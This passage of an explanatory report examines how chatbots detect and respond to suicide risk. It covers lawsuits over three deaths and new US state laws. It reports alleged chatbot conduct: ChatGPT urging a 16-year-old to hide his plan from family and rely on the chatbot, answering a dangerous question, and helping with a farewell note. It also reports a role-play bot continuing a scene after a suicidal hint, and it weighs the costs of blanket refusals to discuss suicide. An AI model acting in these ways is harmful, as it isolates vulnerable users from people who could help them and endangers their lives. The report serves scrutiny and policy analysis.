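If this account is accurate, the chatbot detected the early statements and even replied with a good question, but its response after that was terrible. It may also have failed to detect the risk in the last exchange. "Coming home" sounds harmless in a romance, but it can mean suicide when a boy who has talked about killing himself says it. A model instructed to play a lover would tend to continue the scene.

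Character.AI said that Sewell had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them sexually explicit. Letting users edit a chatbot's replies gives them an unusual degree of control, and it makes a transcript harder to interpret because the user may have written some of the chatbot's lines. But the company's explanation covered only the explicit messages, not the replies about suicide. By the time Garcia sued, the app had begun showing a crisis line when users typed certain phrases about self-harm. In late 2025 the company stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18.

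### Adam Raine and 377 flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, includes an unusually detailed account of what OpenAI's software allegedly detected.

| What the family's lawyers report | Number |
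|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week in December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week by April 2025 | more than 20 |

The lawyers present these scores as a record that OpenAI's systems made at the time, but the lawyers may have produced them afterward by running Adam's chats through the company's public moderation tool. The family had some of these counts when it first sued, before OpenAI would have had to hand over internal records. If they did use the public tool, the scores show what the software could detect, but not what anyone at OpenAI could have seen on a dashboard.

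The threshold doesn't seem to have been the problem, because OpenAI would have had 23 chances to act even if it had counted only scores above 90%. A running total would also pick up the rise from two or three flags a week to more than 20. According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16, and by March he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day.

The comparison of 213 mentions with 1,275 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count doesn't separate harmful replies from referrals to the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which also mention suicide.

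On his last night, Adam uploaded a photo showing that he was preparing to end his life. The moderation tool scored it at 0% for self-harm. The lawyers contrast this with OpenAI's documentation, which they quote as giving an accuracy of up to 99.8% on self-harm content. But because so few ordinary messages concern suicide, a tool that never flagged anything could have an even higher accuracy.

The conversational model was better at detecting risk than the classifier. In the complaint, ChatGPT's reply to Adam's follow-up includes the line "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it," and ChatGPT allegedly answered his question. On Ash, the conversational model also recognized risk that the classifier had missed, but it then gave crisis resources.

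### What the family says went wrong after that

The family blames OpenAI's written rules for part of this. They say that in 2022 ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 the company allegedly told it to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and never to change the subject or quit the conversation. The lawyers add that OpenAI also told ChatGPT to assume good intentions and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. If that reading is fair, the rules discouraged the direct question that QPR begins with.

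In the most disturbing exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT urged him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." This steered a person at risk away from involving his family and toward the chatbot, which is a much more serious failure than not repeating a crisis number.

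Edelson PC argues that OpenAI could have ended these conversations, since ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics. The comparison shows that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse, but refusing to provide lyrics doesn't harm the user, and ending every conversation about suicide could leave a teenager alone at night. OpenAI would address the family's complaint better if ChatGPT withheld dangerous information, kept talking, and alerted a parent than if it returned to the 2022 rule.

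The lawyers also say that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but 73.5% when the company later used conversations of several turns. The tests may have differed in ways other than length, but OpenAI acknowledged on the day the family sued that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. He had also told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according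 to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

OpenAI also pointed to its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Whatever the argument's legal value, the prohibition is no use as a safety measure, because a person in crisis can't be expected to follow terms of use.

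The other arguments matter more. To win, the family has to prove that ChatGPT caused the death, and Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts makes that harder. But for safety, that history made every later message more worrying, and Adam had told the chatbot about it. If ChatGPT really gave more than 100 referrals, the case is strong evidence that repeating a referral is not enough. Both sides could be right about their numbers, since a chatbot can recommend help in one reply and do harm in the next.

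Outsiders can't yet weigh the two accounts fairly. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint used selective excerpts and that the company had given the transcripts to the court under seal. In December 2025, it added that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what becomes public.

### Sophie Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT and not her therapist

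In the third case, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found a log of nearly 1,800 pages on Rottenberg's laptop, recording her conversations with a ChatGPT therapist named Harry. Rottenberg's parents shared the log with a reporter for NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) and chose not to sue.

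In a *New York Times* essay in August 2025, the journalist Laura Reiley wrote that her daughter Sophie had told ChatGPT outright that she planned to kill herself, and had asked it to help improve her farewell note. Sophie was seeing a human therapist, who, according to Reiley, "had no idea that she was suicidal". Her parents and best friend didn't know either.

Sophie stated her plan, so noticing the risk and asking about it were hardly the difficulty. ChatGPT encouraged her to seek help and recommended 988, though NPR reports that it's unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Helping with the note was a bad response, which Transluce still found in a few recent models. But the larger failure was in escalation, because neither the software nor anyone at OpenAI had a way to pass on information that her therapist urgently needed.

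Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter Sophie from opening up to other people. She may be right, and critics of user-led navigation fear this effect. But Sophie might otherwise have told nobody, as many people with suicidal thoughts do, or she might have confided in ChatGPT because it couldn't report her. Nobody can tell from a chat log which is true. OpenAI introduced its Trusted Contact feature more than a year after her death, and it would have helped only if she had chosen to set it up.

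| Step | Sewell Setzer | Adam Raine | Sophie Rottenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Worked at first, but may have failed at the end | Worked many times, but the classifier missed the last photo | Worked |
| Asking | The character asked about a plan | The company's rules allegedly discouraged it | Mattered less, because she stated her plan |
| Responding | Failed | Allegedly failed, despite many referrals | Mixed |
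| Escalating | No sign that anyone was told | Referrals only | Referrals only |

The first two columns of cases rest largely on allegations. The three deaths also became public because something went badly wrong, so they can't show which step fails most often. But the main problem in all three was something other than a failure to detect that the person was suicidal.

### Where the lawsuits stand

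The first major ruling came in Garcia's case in May 2025. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The judge also treated the app as a "product", as K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains, and let claims against a technology company behind the app go ahead. Treating the app as a product helps families because the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it took reasonable care.

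A judge at this early stage assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling established only that the claims could be heard. The parties settled before that happened. Dupré reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale in October 2026. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, so other families may wait longer and recover less.

Most of the California cases against OpenAI now form a single proceeding. On February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits, including the Raines' (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a judge took over the group.

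Five of the eight cases discussed in the original petition concerned deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three were adults, so age checks and parental alerts would not have protected them.

The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner and tendency to agree with users made people dependent on it. Memory is harder to fault than the other two, because a chatbot also needs it to connect warning signs from different days. The more reasonable complaint is that OpenAI used memory to make ChatGPT more personal before using it for safety.

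By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the small local news site The San Francisco Focal. One newer case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family's lawyers say in a Tech Justice Law press release (2026) that he had no history of mental health problems, and that ChatGPT led him unprompted into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

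These are one side's claims, but they describe a problem that a detector may not be built to catch. A classifier that reads only the user's messages might not flag a teenager's questions about the good life, even if the chatbot's answers were becoming bleaker. To detect this, the developer would have to check the chatbot's messages too.

A separate federal wrongful-death suit concerns ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it, ruling that the state proceedings wouldn't resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

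State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states cite failing to discourage suicide as one of many examples, along with dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data.

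A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which could make these cases easier to win than the families'. But the eight states use the same outside lawyers and their lawsuits share large parts of their text, so the suits shouldn't count as eight independent investigations. As of early December 2026, the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED.

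### California's crisis protocol

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is the most detailed of the early state laws on suicide and companion chatbots. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT arguably fits the definition, since many people use it for company, but a court may have to decide.

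An operator can't let a companion chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol has to include a notice that refers users who express any of these to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator also has to publish details of the protocol on its website.

The law adds protections for users the operator knows are minors. By default, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours during continuing use that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

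From July 2027, operators also have to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report covers how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal ideation. They have to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law doesn't name any.

### New York, Illinois and the laws of 2026

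New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation and self-harm, and to refer users to a crisis service when the system detects either. Operators must also remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Unlike California's break reminder, this one also applies to adults. Users can't sue under the law, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

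New York defines a companion more narrowly, as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. A company could argue that its assistant isn't designed to do all three, even if some users treat it as their closest friend.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals can use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but can't let it communicate with clients therapeutically or make therapeutic decisions on its own.

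They also can't allow AI to "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, that could stop a therapist from using a classifier that alerts them when a client's messages suggest suicidal thoughts. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist had no such alert. The legislature was presumably trying to prevent software from replacing clinical judgment, but an alert like this would bring a clinician into the conversation.

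The Illinois law also applies unevenly. The purpose-built chatbot Ash stopped serving people in the state, while general-purpose assistants that don't advertise therapy remained available. People there can therefore still discuss suicide with ChatGPT, but not with Ash, whose maker has published an audit of how it handles such conversations.

Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, both due to take effect in January 2027. Washington's HB 2225 requires a protocol for identifying suicidal ideation and self-harm. It also prohibits manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged, including encouraging them to rely only on the chatbot or to keep information from their parents. These prohibitions address the conduct the Raine family describes much more closely than a rule about crisis numbers does.

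### Why the FDA has little to do with most of these chatbots

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The agency judges intent largely by what the maker claims. A company needs the agency's authorization to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but a company whose chatbot offers help with stress can often call it a low-risk wellness product, which the agency generally leaves alone. The makers of general-purpose assistants make no medical claims for them.

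The FDA's outside advisers on digital health met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, none of which the agency had authorized by then. They considered a hypothetical chatbot that treats adults with depression, including how its maker should monitor for suicidal thoughts. Their advice doesn't bind the agency or cover chatbots whose makers claim no medical purpose.

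This arrangement puts the heaviest burden on companies that are open about treating illness. Woebot closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Those requirements are useful because a company seeking authorization has to provide evidence that its product is safe and effective for patients. But the companies whose products receive the most disclosures never have to provide that evidence.

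### Hints, refusals and long conversations

Most of these laws rely on referrals, which chatbots in the refusal audit almost always gave after a first disclosure. The laws do much less to address the harder problems.

| Problem | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect signals | Referral if the user "expresses" suicidal ideation, with no rule on hints | Reasonable efforts at detection, with no rule on hints | No detection requirement |
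| The user declines help | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Long conversations | Break reminders every three hours for known minors | Reminders every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | No rule |

The word "expresses" leaves room to argue about whether hints count. A wish not to wake up is level 1 ideation on the C-SSRS, so a company that uses the scale as its evidence-based method should count it, but a company that acts only on the word "suicide" could claim that anything more ambiguous doesn't qualify. New York's "reasonable efforts" standard may prove stricter over time, because a detector that misses hints looks less reasonable as better detectors become available.

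None of the three laws specifies what a chatbot should do after a user turns down the crisis referral. Under California's rule, a chatbot could show a crisis line, accept the refusal and discuss an unrelated topic for the rest of the conversation. Scripting the chatbot's response in detail could encourage stock replies, but lawmakers could instead require each company's published protocol to explain how its chatbot handles a refusal.

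The three-hour reminders address only long, unbroken sessions. Adam Raine averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, which would have triggered about one reminder a day, and only if he used it without a break. Someone who has ten short chats a day for six months might never get one. None of the three laws requires a company to look for patterns across conversations, such as the tenfold rise in flagged messages that Adam's family alleges.

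SB 243's crisis notice might have helped Sewell Setzer, whose app appears to have had no such notice when he died. It would have added little for Adam or Sophie, since ChatGPT had already referred both of them to help. The annual reports won't show cases like theirs, because operators have to count referrals but not the people referred or what happened to them afterward. A company that showed one teenager a crisis line 100 times would report the same number as one that showed it once to each of 100 people.
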